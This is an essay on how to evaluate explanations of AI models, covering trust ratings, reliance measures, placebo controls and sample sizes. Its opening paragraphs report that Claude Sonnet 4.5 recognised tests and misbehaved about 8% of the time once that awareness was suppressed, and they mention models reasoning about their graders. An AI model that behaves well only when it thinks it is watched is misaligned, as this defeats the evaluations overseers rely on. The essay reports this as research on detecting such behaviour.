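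Their best example of interpretability doing something ordinary testing could not is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

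The 8% misbehaviour rate could partly be a side effect of the intervention, since interfering with a model's internals might make it behave badly for reasons unrelated to its awareness of the test. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. One check is to subtract random directions of the same size. If doing so also produced a rate of 8%, awareness of the test would not explain the result.

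An interpretability result can improve a measurement without changing any decision. System cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests, would be the natural place to record a changed decision. Karvonen and colleagues describe the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. In both, Anthropic uses interpretability on questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model recognises a test without saying so or is reasoning about whoever is grading it. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. These warnings are reasonable, but they leave open whether any of the findings changed what Anthropic did. Developers could settle this in future cards by stating what they had planned to do, what they did instead because of the interpretability result, and which simpler tests had missed the problem.

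## Measuring whether people trust a prediction

As an example of a study with human subjects, Murdoch and colleagues describe asking people how much they trust a model's predictions. Explanations often raise these ratings. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a loan-approval experiment in which the average trust rating on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. A lender could still be worse off if its staff also became more willing to accept the model's mistakes. Whether the explanations helped depends on how people used the predictions and whether the ones they followed were right.

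### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers often leave trust undefined. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers. Only 22 defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. Vereschak and colleagues prefer one from research on automation, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will achieve a person's goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Under this definition, someone with nothing to lose may be confident in a prediction but has no need to trust it.

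Reliance is what a person does with a prediction. A patient may trust a doctor's advice but be unable to afford the treatment, or distrust the advice and follow it because there is no alternative. Similarly, a loan officer may follow a score only because the bank requires it. (The terms vary between papers. When Vereschak and colleagues classify measures of behaviour, they call following a recommendation "compliance" and use "reliance" for asking for one.)

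Appropriate reliance means following predictions that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. It concerns individual predictions, so a person's overall level of trust doesn't show whether their reliance is appropriate. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that is right only half the time but makes errors in a pattern. Such a classifier might be right about 90% of a lender's established customers and 10% of its new ones, with equal numbers of each. An explanation that revealed the pattern would let a loan officer follow the model for established customers, do the opposite for new ones, and be right 90% of the time. The officer would accept only half of the predictions and might rate their trust in the model as low, even though the explanation was very useful.

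Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They consider a model trustworthy if it can keep to a particular "contract", such as predicting defaults accurately or not discriminating by race. If people trust a model because of its polished interface, their trust is unwarranted, because they would still trust the model if it got worse. This is true even though a company that can afford a polished interface may also have built a good model.

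To test how much of people's trust in a model is warranted, a researcher can measure the trust, make the model better or worse, and measure it again. A larger change indicates that more of the trust is warranted. Suppose people rate their trust in an accurate model at 5.0 out of 7 and in a damaged version at 3.5. With explanations, the ratings are 5.8 and 5.6. The explanations raise trust in both models but shrink the gap between them from 1.5 points to 0.2.

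Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers came close to this test, since participants rated both a clean model and one with a planted shortcut. People can respond to the damage only if something reveals it, such as feedback on earlier predictions. If the ratings stay the same, participants may not have seen any evidence of the damage.

### Ratings, questionnaires and rankings

A trust rating measures the attitude people report, which their decisions alone cannot show. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their trust in an AI system after seeing visual explanations, both with and without a text written by a language model. Adding the text raised the average rating by 0.387 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 65% of participants gave a higher rating with the text. The ratings alone cannot show whether people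 came to trust correct predictions more or incorrect ones.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a positive correlation between explainability and trust, but the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Combining trust ratings from many studies also does not show whether the models deserved the trust.

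Many researchers measure trust with a single question, such as how much participants trust the system. This is quick, but nobody knows which score would be appropriate for a model that is right 80% of the time. A questionnaire with several questions can cover vulnerability and expectations separately. For a validated questionnaire, earlier research has also checked that the questions measure what they are supposed to.

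Researchers often lose the advantage of a validated questionnaire by changing its questions, because even replacing a word can undermine the validation. Among 32 papers that used questionnaires with several questions, Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different questionnaires. Nineteen of the papers had modified an existing one, and eight of these did not report the changes. One of the most popular questionnaires also includes reversed questions about distrust, which many researchers now consider a separate attitude rather than a low level of trust.

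People's answers also depend on when they are asked. A mistake early in an experiment can lower trust for a long time, and people asked only at the end may give too much weight to the last few predictions.

Participants can rank several explanations by how much they would trust them, as in the small study of hierarchical explanations that Singh and colleagues describe. Researchers then do not have to interpret what a score of 4 means, and the ranking can reveal a preference that separate ratings would miss. But one explanation always ranks first, even if all of them are useless, and it may be the one that makes the model's mistakes hardest to notice.

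### Agreement, switching and stakes

The simplest measure of behaviour is agreement, the share of predictions that a person accepts. It records a choice rather than an opinion, but it also counts cases where the person would have given the same answer without the model.

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, compared people's agreement with the model to their agreement with the truth. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some workers saw three highlighted words that had influenced the model's prediction, but nobody saw the prediction itself. The researchers then calculated a trust coefficient,

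T = I(people's answers, model's answers) / I(people's answers, true answers),

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one set of answers reveals about another. (The original formula divides both quantities by the average time per answer, which cancels out.) A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers follow the model more closely than the truth. With two equally common answers, this happens roughly when people repeat more than half of the model's mistakes.

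The coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with words chosen by LIME, and 1.215 with words chosen by a simpler method based on correlations. The simpler method also raised the workers' overall accuracy from 78.0% to 84.5% and cut their average time from 8.9 seconds to 6.7, but they apparently became more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. The coefficient is better understood as a measure of the model's influence than of trust, because the workers never saw the model's predictions.

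Another approach is to ask for a decision before showing the prediction, and then count how often people who disagreed with the model change their minds. This excludes cases where they already agreed with the model. Suppose a person disagrees with a model in 30 two-choice cases, and the model is right in 18 of them. If the person switches in 20 cases, the switch ratio is two-thirds. The same ratio could come from switching in all 18 cases where the model is right and two where it is wrong, a net gain of 16 correct answers, or in eight where it is right and all 12 where it is wrong, a net loss of four. Few real systems ask for a decision first, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

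These measures capture trust only when people have something at stake. Vereschak and colleagues found real consequences, such as money or a delay, in only 20 of 65 quantitative studies. Most of the others used virtual consequences, such as game points or simulated accidents. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

Paying participants gives them a reason to care, though they may ignore a very small bonus and perform worse under the pressure of a very large one. How they are paid also affects which errors they try to avoid. With a flat bonus for every correct decision, participants lose the same amount whether they follow a wrong prediction or reject a right one. At the bank in the earlier example, a missed fraud costs five times as much as a blocked honest payment, so a flat bonus would give participants too little reason to avoid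 missing fraud.

People in a trust study must also need the model's help. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets in a popular benchmark for explaining text classifiers, and judged only two or three suitable for studying trust. In the others, people could easily find the answer themselves, or a wrong answer would do no harm.

### Separating right predictions from wrong ones

Agreement becomes much more informative when researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong predictions. Of the 25 papers in Vereschak and colleagues' review that recorded behaviour, only four broke it down in such detail. The calculation needs two acceptance rates:

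a(right) = right predictions accepted / all right predictions

a(wrong) = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions.

The difference, a(right) − a(wrong), is 100 percentage points for someone who accepts every right prediction and no wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or chooses at random. A related measure is

d′ = z(a(right)) − z(a(wrong)).

Here z(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle of a standard bell curve, that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64.

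The measure, d′, comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each prediction gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the person accepts the prediction if this impression is above a threshold. Right predictions usually make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. If both sets follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

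In an invented study, people decide 100 cases that each have two possible answers. The model is right in 80 cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 17 (85%) |
| Total accepted | 74 | 93 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 79 |
| Difference between acceptance rates | 30 points | 10 points |
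| d′ | 0.84 | 0.61 |

With only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong answer must give the right one. The number of correct decisions is therefore 64 + 10 = 74 without explanations and 76 + 3 = 79 with them. (In a task with many possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.)

People who saw explanations were worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A study that measured only agreement would miss this and report a large increase in trust, from 74 to 93, while one that measured only accuracy would report a five-point improvement. People who saw explanations rejected seven answers, four of which were right, so they made 79 correct decisions, one fewer than if they had accepted every answer.

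With the same acceptance rates, the explanations would raise people's accuracy only if the model were right more than 70% of the time. If the model were right half the time, the explanations would lower people's accuracy from 65% to 55%. Even with the original model, the explanations would leave people worse off if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

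Unlike d′, the difference shrinks when people accept almost everything. Suppose the explanations had only made people more willing to accept answers, without affecting how well they could tell right from wrong. If they then accepted 85% of the wrong answers, they would have accepted 97% of the right ones, a difference of 12 points. So most of the fall from 30 points to 10 reflects a lower threshold for accepting an answer.

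The lower d′ reflects the rest, but this amounts to fewer than two answers out of 80. When an acceptance rate is close to 0% or 100%, a few answers can change d′ considerably, and d′ has no finite value if someone accepts every right answer. If researchers report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, readers can see where any change comes from.

### Placebo and actionable explanations

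Two experiments from late 2025 tested whether people rate useful explanations higher than empty ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles to teach workers on Mechanical Turk about forks and pins, two ways of attacking pieces. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles with a computer that recommended moves, then tried up to five without help. One group received no explanations, and another received placebo explanations, such as that the recommended move was the most advantageous. A third received explanations they could reuse on other puzzles, such as that the pawn was attacking the king and rook at once.

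The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so faster solutions with fewer mistakes scored higher. On the test puzzles, the group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, the placebo group 0.102, and the group without explanations 0.110. For a puzzle solved in two moves, 0.129 corresponds to 30 seconds and 0.102 to 48. Only the advantage over the placebo group was statistically significant.

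Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation, even an empty one, to satisfy people more than none. But participants' ratings of the practice, the computer and its explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

The performance results need some caution because the researchers excluded puzzles that people left unfinished, took very long on or made many mistakes in. This removed 163 of the 371 test attempts and left 70 of the 97 people. People who didn't finish a puzzle may have learned little, so excluding those attempts could distort the comparison.

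The follow-up was larger and excluded less. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 people through Prolific, another recruitment service, and split them into three groups of 63. Participants chose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. After ten practice scenarios, they completed ten more without help and earned a bonus for accurate choices. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments, while a placebo might be only that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits.

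People who received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Their errors were significantly smaller than the placebo group's, and they earned significantly higher bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet people were equally satisfied with the computer whether its explanations were useful or empty. An equivalence test showed that any difference in satisfaction was probably smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale. This is stronger evidence than the chess study's, because that study's small sample could explain why it found no difference.

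Other ratings were somewhat informative. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice (correlation −0.39 between rating and error) and to the explanations (−0.32). But they had already seen their errors and bonuses during the test, so they may have been rating their own success.

These experiments measured satisfaction and learning, not trust or reliance. They show that some ratings do not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, but not that empty explanations make people follow wrong predictions. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which real and placebo explanations increased trust in a nutrition app by similar amounts. By contrast, they also cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps.

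### False trust in answers from language models

Language models can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how this affects people who cannot easily check the answer. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems.

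Five groups of 25 people took part. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

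The acceptance rates in the table are from Palod and colleagues, and the last two columns follow from them.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 |
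| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation increased the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and the full reasoning increased it as much as the two-sided arguments did. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning and the one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

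The results are similar on the researchers' own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other groups.

These comparisons are imprecise because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the 15-point improvement from showing the full reasoning would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. The experiment therefore can't establish that the explanations helped, or that one kind was better than another.

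Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though the model produced the full reasoning before its answer and a different model wrote the argument afterwards. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted more answers but judged fewer correctly. They accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not find it helpful. Part of the link between helpfulness and acceptance may arise because a person who already believes an answer is more likely to call its explanation helpful.

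Earlier research also supports the worry about persuasive explanations. Palod and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system, whether or not it was right. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found the same pattern with explanations from language models. These studies are better evidence of the problem than the exam experiment.

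### Do explanations help people check the answer?

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. They were trying to explain why people given AI advice and explanations rarely do better than both the AI alone and people alone. A suggested route through a maze is easy to check because anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap over a bird's wing shows where a classifier found evidence, but someone who doesn't know the species still can't tell whether the label is right.

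Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues developed a related account, in which people may follow wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. The exam experiment illustrates this. Its base pay was about $9 an hour, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. If checking an answer properly raised a participant's chance of judging it correctly from 54% to 90%, the check would be worth 9 cents on average, or 36 seconds of the participant's time. Hardly anyone could check an advanced physics problem that quickly, so it would be reasonable not to try. On this account, an explanation can reduce over-reliance by making the check quicker, and higher stakes can reduce it by making the check more worthwhile.

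Some evidence fits this. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues reduced reliance on wrong answers by showing people either sources they could check or inconsistencies. In the exam experiment, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation, and none of the groups given explanations did better. This result would be expected if people who can already check an answer have little use for an explanation.

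Other evidence fits the account less well. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, even randomly highlighted words raised accuracy, although they can't help anyone check a prediction. In the film-review experiment, Schmidt and Biessmann's highlights made decisions faster but also seemed to draw people towards the model's mistakes. Reading the highlighted words, which were evidence for the model's answer, is quicker than reading the whole review but doesn't check that answer. An explanation that saves effort can therefore increase over-reliance.

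The exam experiment also included people who had no idea how to solve a problem. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and between 56.7% and 58.9% when they saw the full reasoning, the summary or the two-sided arguments. If they could not check the answer, the account does not explain why they did better with explanations. They may have been checking after all, since spotting a contradiction or an arithmetic slip is easier than solving the problem, and chance could also explain some of the improvement. But if any improvement counts as evidence of checking, no experiment could refute the account. Researchers would need to measure checking separately, for instance by planting an error in one step of the explanation and asking participants to find it.

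The account is still a useful guide for designing explanations, because it requires the designer to say how a person could use the explanation to discover that the model is wrong. Many heatmaps and lists of important features are very little help with this.

### When higher trust is a legitimate aim

People sometimes trust a good model too little. The bank's reviewers, who sometimes overruled the fraud score on a hunch, would have saved money by trusting it more. People in the 100-case example who accepted 74 answers would have done better to accept all 100.

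Jacovi and colleagues therefore accept increasing trust as a goal for explanations, provided that the model is trustworthy for a stated contract. They consider increasing distrust in an untrustworthy model an equally valid goal. An explanation can also make a model more trustworthy. In their example of the classifier whose errors follow a pattern, the explanation shows users when to rely on the classifier.

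Explaining the model's reasoning may not be the best way to increase trust. People also trust a doctor because of a long record of correct diagnoses, and Jacovi and colleagues consider trust based on a model's performance just as legitimate, if the tests resemble the cases that users will face. The bank could show reviewers how much money the score would have saved last month. If this reduced bad hunches as much as explaining each score in detail did, the bank would not need the explanations for that purpose. Researchers who want to show that explanations are worth providing should therefore compare them with a plain statement of the model's record.

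Trying to increase trust is riskier when the model may change or when users may have information the model lacks. Reviewers who had learned to follow the fraud score without question would probably keep following it after fraudsters changed their tactics, and would stop acting on information that the score leaves out. To claim that an explanation builds warranted trust, a developer should show that people accept more of the model's correct predictions, and that they accept fewer predictions when the model gets worse.

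## Designing the study: tasks, controls and sample size

An explanation can help people with one task and hinder them with another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Different versions of the model made almost the same predictions but used either two or eight features, and only some displayed their weights. Participants practised on 10 apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

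People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so a researcher who measured only that would have called the display a success. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did when following it would have helped. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too many numbers to take in.

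The task has to match the claim. Four common tasks are choosing the better of two models, predicting a model's output, finding a model's faults, and making decisions with a model's advice.

### Choosing the better of two models

Some of the best-known early experiments of this kind come from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. It describes two classifiers trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts, in which header words such as "Posting" happened to predict the label, and the other from a version with many of these misleading words removed. The original classifier was more accurate on further posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%).

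Workers on Mechanical Turk saw six posts, with the words that most influenced each classifier highlighted, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each. The highlights came from either LIME or a simpler method, and the posts were either chosen at random or selected to cover many different words. People were good at picking the right classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and the posts selected to cover many words.

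The task is worth testing because anyone who relied on the usual accuracy test would have picked the wrong classifier. But no group saw the posts and predictions without highlights, so we can't tell how much the highlights helped. All 400 people also judged the same pair of classifiers. A hundred people are enough to measure performance on that pair to within about ten points, but with only one pair, the result may not hold for other classifiers. People might have done much worse if the misleading words had been harder to notice than "Posting".

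Ribeiro and colleagues also asked workers to repair the bad classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten workers each produced a new classifier, five more people revised each of those, and another five revised each of the results, giving 250 classifiers in the last round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the unfamiliar web pages rose. Accuracy on new data is a better outcome measure than a stated preference because it shows whether the classifier improved. It would have been useful to add a group that deleted words from a list of the most common ones, without LIME.

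Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) used a similar task in the paper that introduced the Grad-CAM heatmap method. They showed 54 workers heatmaps from two image classifiers and asked which classifier seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. They used only images that both classifiers had labelled correctly. The average rating favoured the more accurate classifier by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

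Adebayo and colleagues later found that the heatmaps from these two methods were unchanged in networks with random weights. The workers may have preferred the classifier whose design produces neater heatmaps, which was also the more accurate one. Showing them heatmaps from untrained copies of both networks would have tested this. If the workers still preferred the same network, their preference could not have come from anything it had learned.

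### Predicting what the model will say

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. But when the model is accurate, people can often predict its output just by knowing the right answer themselves. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) warns that high scores on this prediction task may simply coincide with the model's high accuracy. If a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 bird photographs, a birdwatcher who ignores the heatmaps and names every bird correctly will predict the classifier's output 90 times.

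*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) used only images that a classifier had got wrong. Workers were told the correct label and asked to guess the classifier's answer from five options. The other four options were random labels from ImageNet's thousand. Some workers also saw five heatmaps, produced by three methods.

In their first experiment, people guessed correctly 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them. But the two conditions used different images, and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version, with the same 200 images in both conditions and no shared workers. The gap grew to ten points. They also sorted the images by the probable reason for the classifier's mistake:

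| Probable reason for the mistake | Images | Correct guesses without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong label looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It went by the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The official label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All images | 200 | 73% | 63% |

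The random options probably explain much of this. If the picture shows one breed of dog and the options are another breed, a bus, a lamp, a violin and a mushroom, people can answer without a heatmap, and seeing five may only distract them. Harder options, such as the classifier's own second to fifth choices, would give people more reason to use the heatmaps. Shen and Huang list other possible reasons, including that heatmaps may work poorly specifically when the classifier fails. Their result still counts against the idea that ordinary users can tell from a heatmap why a system went wrong.

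The table also shows how much depends on the choice of cases. A researcher who happened to test only the 44 images in the second row might have reported a small benefit. (The benefits in the second and third rows were not statistically significant.)

### Finding the fault

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies is probably the most famous example of an explanation exposing a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who all had some training in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered both questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

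| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large and in the right direction, because nobody should trust this classifier. But 12 students had already thought of snow after seeing the photographs and the classifier's two mistakes, and a few more might have thought of it on a second look. Ribeiro and colleagues could not measure this effect because they had no group that answered twice without explanations. They also did not test a classifier that deserved trust, so a student who became suspicious of any model after seeing a heatmap would have counted as a success.

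Adebayo and colleagues' later study of dog breeds did include a clean model, and the explanations helped far less when nobody had warned the participants. Part of the difference may be that the two mistakes in the wolf experiment already strongly suggested that the model was relying on snow.

### Deciding with the model's advice

In the task closest to most real uses, participants make a decision after seeing the model's prediction. The researcher can count the correct decisions or add up the costs of the decisions, as in the bank example. But if the model is far more accurate than the participants, they can do very well by always accepting its prediction, and if it is far less accurate, they can do well by ignoring it. In either case, an explanation can't improve their decisions much.

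*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) used models about as accurate as the people they advised. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law-school admission test. People with the model's advice were generally more accurate than either the people or the model alone, so the tasks left room for help. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, because people accepted more of the model's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

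### Eleven graduate students

Murdoch and colleagues (2019) use *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) as their example of a study of trust. Singh, Murdoch and Yu all worked on the 2019 paper too. Their method scores how much single words or small image patches contribute to a prediction, then joins neighbours step by step into larger groups. For the phrase "not very good", it might first join "very good" as strongly positive and then show that adding "not" makes the whole phrase negative.

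The participants were 11 graduate students at the researchers' university who had taken a class in machine learning. The study compared the new method with three older ones on film reviews, handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. In one part of the survey, each student tried 36 times to pick the more accurate of two models, three times for each combination of method and dataset. The less accurate model was a copy of the other with some of its weights scrambled. On ImageNet, scrambling 0.8% of the weights lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%.

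Each question showed one prediction that only the good model got right and one that only the damaged model got right, so the students could not just pick the model with the correct answer.

But each method received only 11 × 3 = 33 answers on each dataset, which is a very small sample. If every answer were a 50/50 guess, a method's score would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33), or about 8.7 points, and would fall between 33% and 67% about 95% of the time.

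This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but all 11 students saw the same three sets of examples. If one set was easy, 11 answers would rise together. When answers come in clusters of *m*, and answers within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, *n* answers carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With three clusters of 11 and a correlation of 0.3, the 33 answers are worth about eight, and the margin of error is about 34 points. This matters less for comparing the methods with one another, because an easy set would help all of them.

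On ImageNet, only the new method beat guessing, but the p-values for its lead over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15. A p-value is the chance of a lead at least that large if the methods were equally good. The tests were one-sided, meaning they were tests only for whether the new method was better. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. Singh and colleagues accurately describe these results as only statistically suggestive.

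The result for trust looks much stronger. Each student also ranked the four methods nine times by how much they inspired trust in a prediction. On ImageNet the new method had an average rank of 3.5, where 4 is the best and random ranking would average 2.5. It ranked significantly higher than every other method for both the photographs and the film reviews, with p-values below 0.005.

But the students ranked only explanations of correct predictions, and the survey told them these came from the good model. A method that made every prediction look convincing, right or wrong, would have done equally well. Singh and colleagues could have tested this by mixing in wrong predictions without labelling them and checking whether the method ranked lower on those.

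The new method was also easy to recognise because its explanations showed an extra row of pictures. Students may have preferred it because it looked more thorough, or because they guessed that their colleagues had invented it.

### Which groups to compare

The size of an explanation's apparent benefit depends on the comparison. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that researchers measure the accuracy of decisions in five ways:

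| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 70% |
| Model alone | 80% |
| People who see the prediction | 76% |
| People who see the prediction and a placebo explanation | 77% |
| People who see the prediction and the real explanation | 79% |

A researcher who compared the last group only with people working alone would report a gain of nine points, but only two of those points come from what the explanation contains. Six come from seeing the model's prediction, and one comes from having something that looks like an explanation. All the groups would still have done better if they had always followed the model's prediction.

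**The model alone** is the easiest comparison to run, because it needs no participants, only scores for the model's predictions. It can also show that people using the AI do worse than the AI would by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the people. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

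Meta-analyses of explanations have found that people make better decisions with an explained prediction than with no help, but that adding the explanation to the prediction brings little or no improvement on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains.

An explanation can still be useful when people using it perform worse than the model alone. For example, a hospital may be legally required to have a doctor make the decision. Then the fair comparison is with doctors who see the prediction without an explanation. But a researcher who claims that people and the model make a better team has to show that the team outperforms both those doctors and the model alone.

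Any claim about the whole system requires a control group of **people alone**, working without the model. If this group does as well as the others, the model adds nothing, and testing its explanations is probably a waste of money.

A **placebo explanation** helps separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its appearance. Shymanski and colleagues propose using one as the standard baseline, in place of no explanation. A good placebo matches the real explanation in length, layout and tone. For heatmaps, the output of an edge detector would be convenient, because it looks like the output of some real methods but doesn't use the model being explained.

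Using the placebo as the only control is risky. Random highlights can distract people from the important words, making the real explanation look good only because it does less harm. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, the useful explanations had a larger advantage over the placebo than over no explanation. A study with both a placebo group and a no-explanation group can show whether an explanation helps or is just less harmful than the placebo.

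Researchers should assign participants to these groups at random. Otherwise, people who enjoy puzzles might pick the version with more to look at, and their skill would make that version seem more helpful than it is.

### How many people and how many cases

To choose a sample size, the researcher has to decide what improvement would be worth detecting. Suppose people make the right decision with probability *p*₁ without the explanation and *p*₂ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

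n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

In most studies each person makes several decisions, and a person who does well on one tends to do well on others, so the formula for clusters applies here too. The last column assumes 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05 between them, so the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many decisions as it would if they were all independent.

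| Accuracy without and with the explanation | Independent answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 6 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 29 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 122 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample. Most explanations that help at all probably help by a few points, so the bottom row is the most realistic. (Six people per group would be too few in any case, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers.)

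The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation between one person's answers. If that correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the bottom row would require 300 people per group. Asking each person to make more decisions would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.2, 20 decisions by one person carry as much information as about 4.2 independent answers, and 100 decisions as much as about 4.8. A researcher can estimate the correlation from a small pilot study.

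Even if all the answers were independent, a study with 33 answers per method would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 31 percentage points, such as 50% against 81%. Significant results from small studies also exaggerate differences. At this sample size, an observed difference has to be at least about 24 points to count as significant, so if the true difference were ten points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by a factor of more than two.

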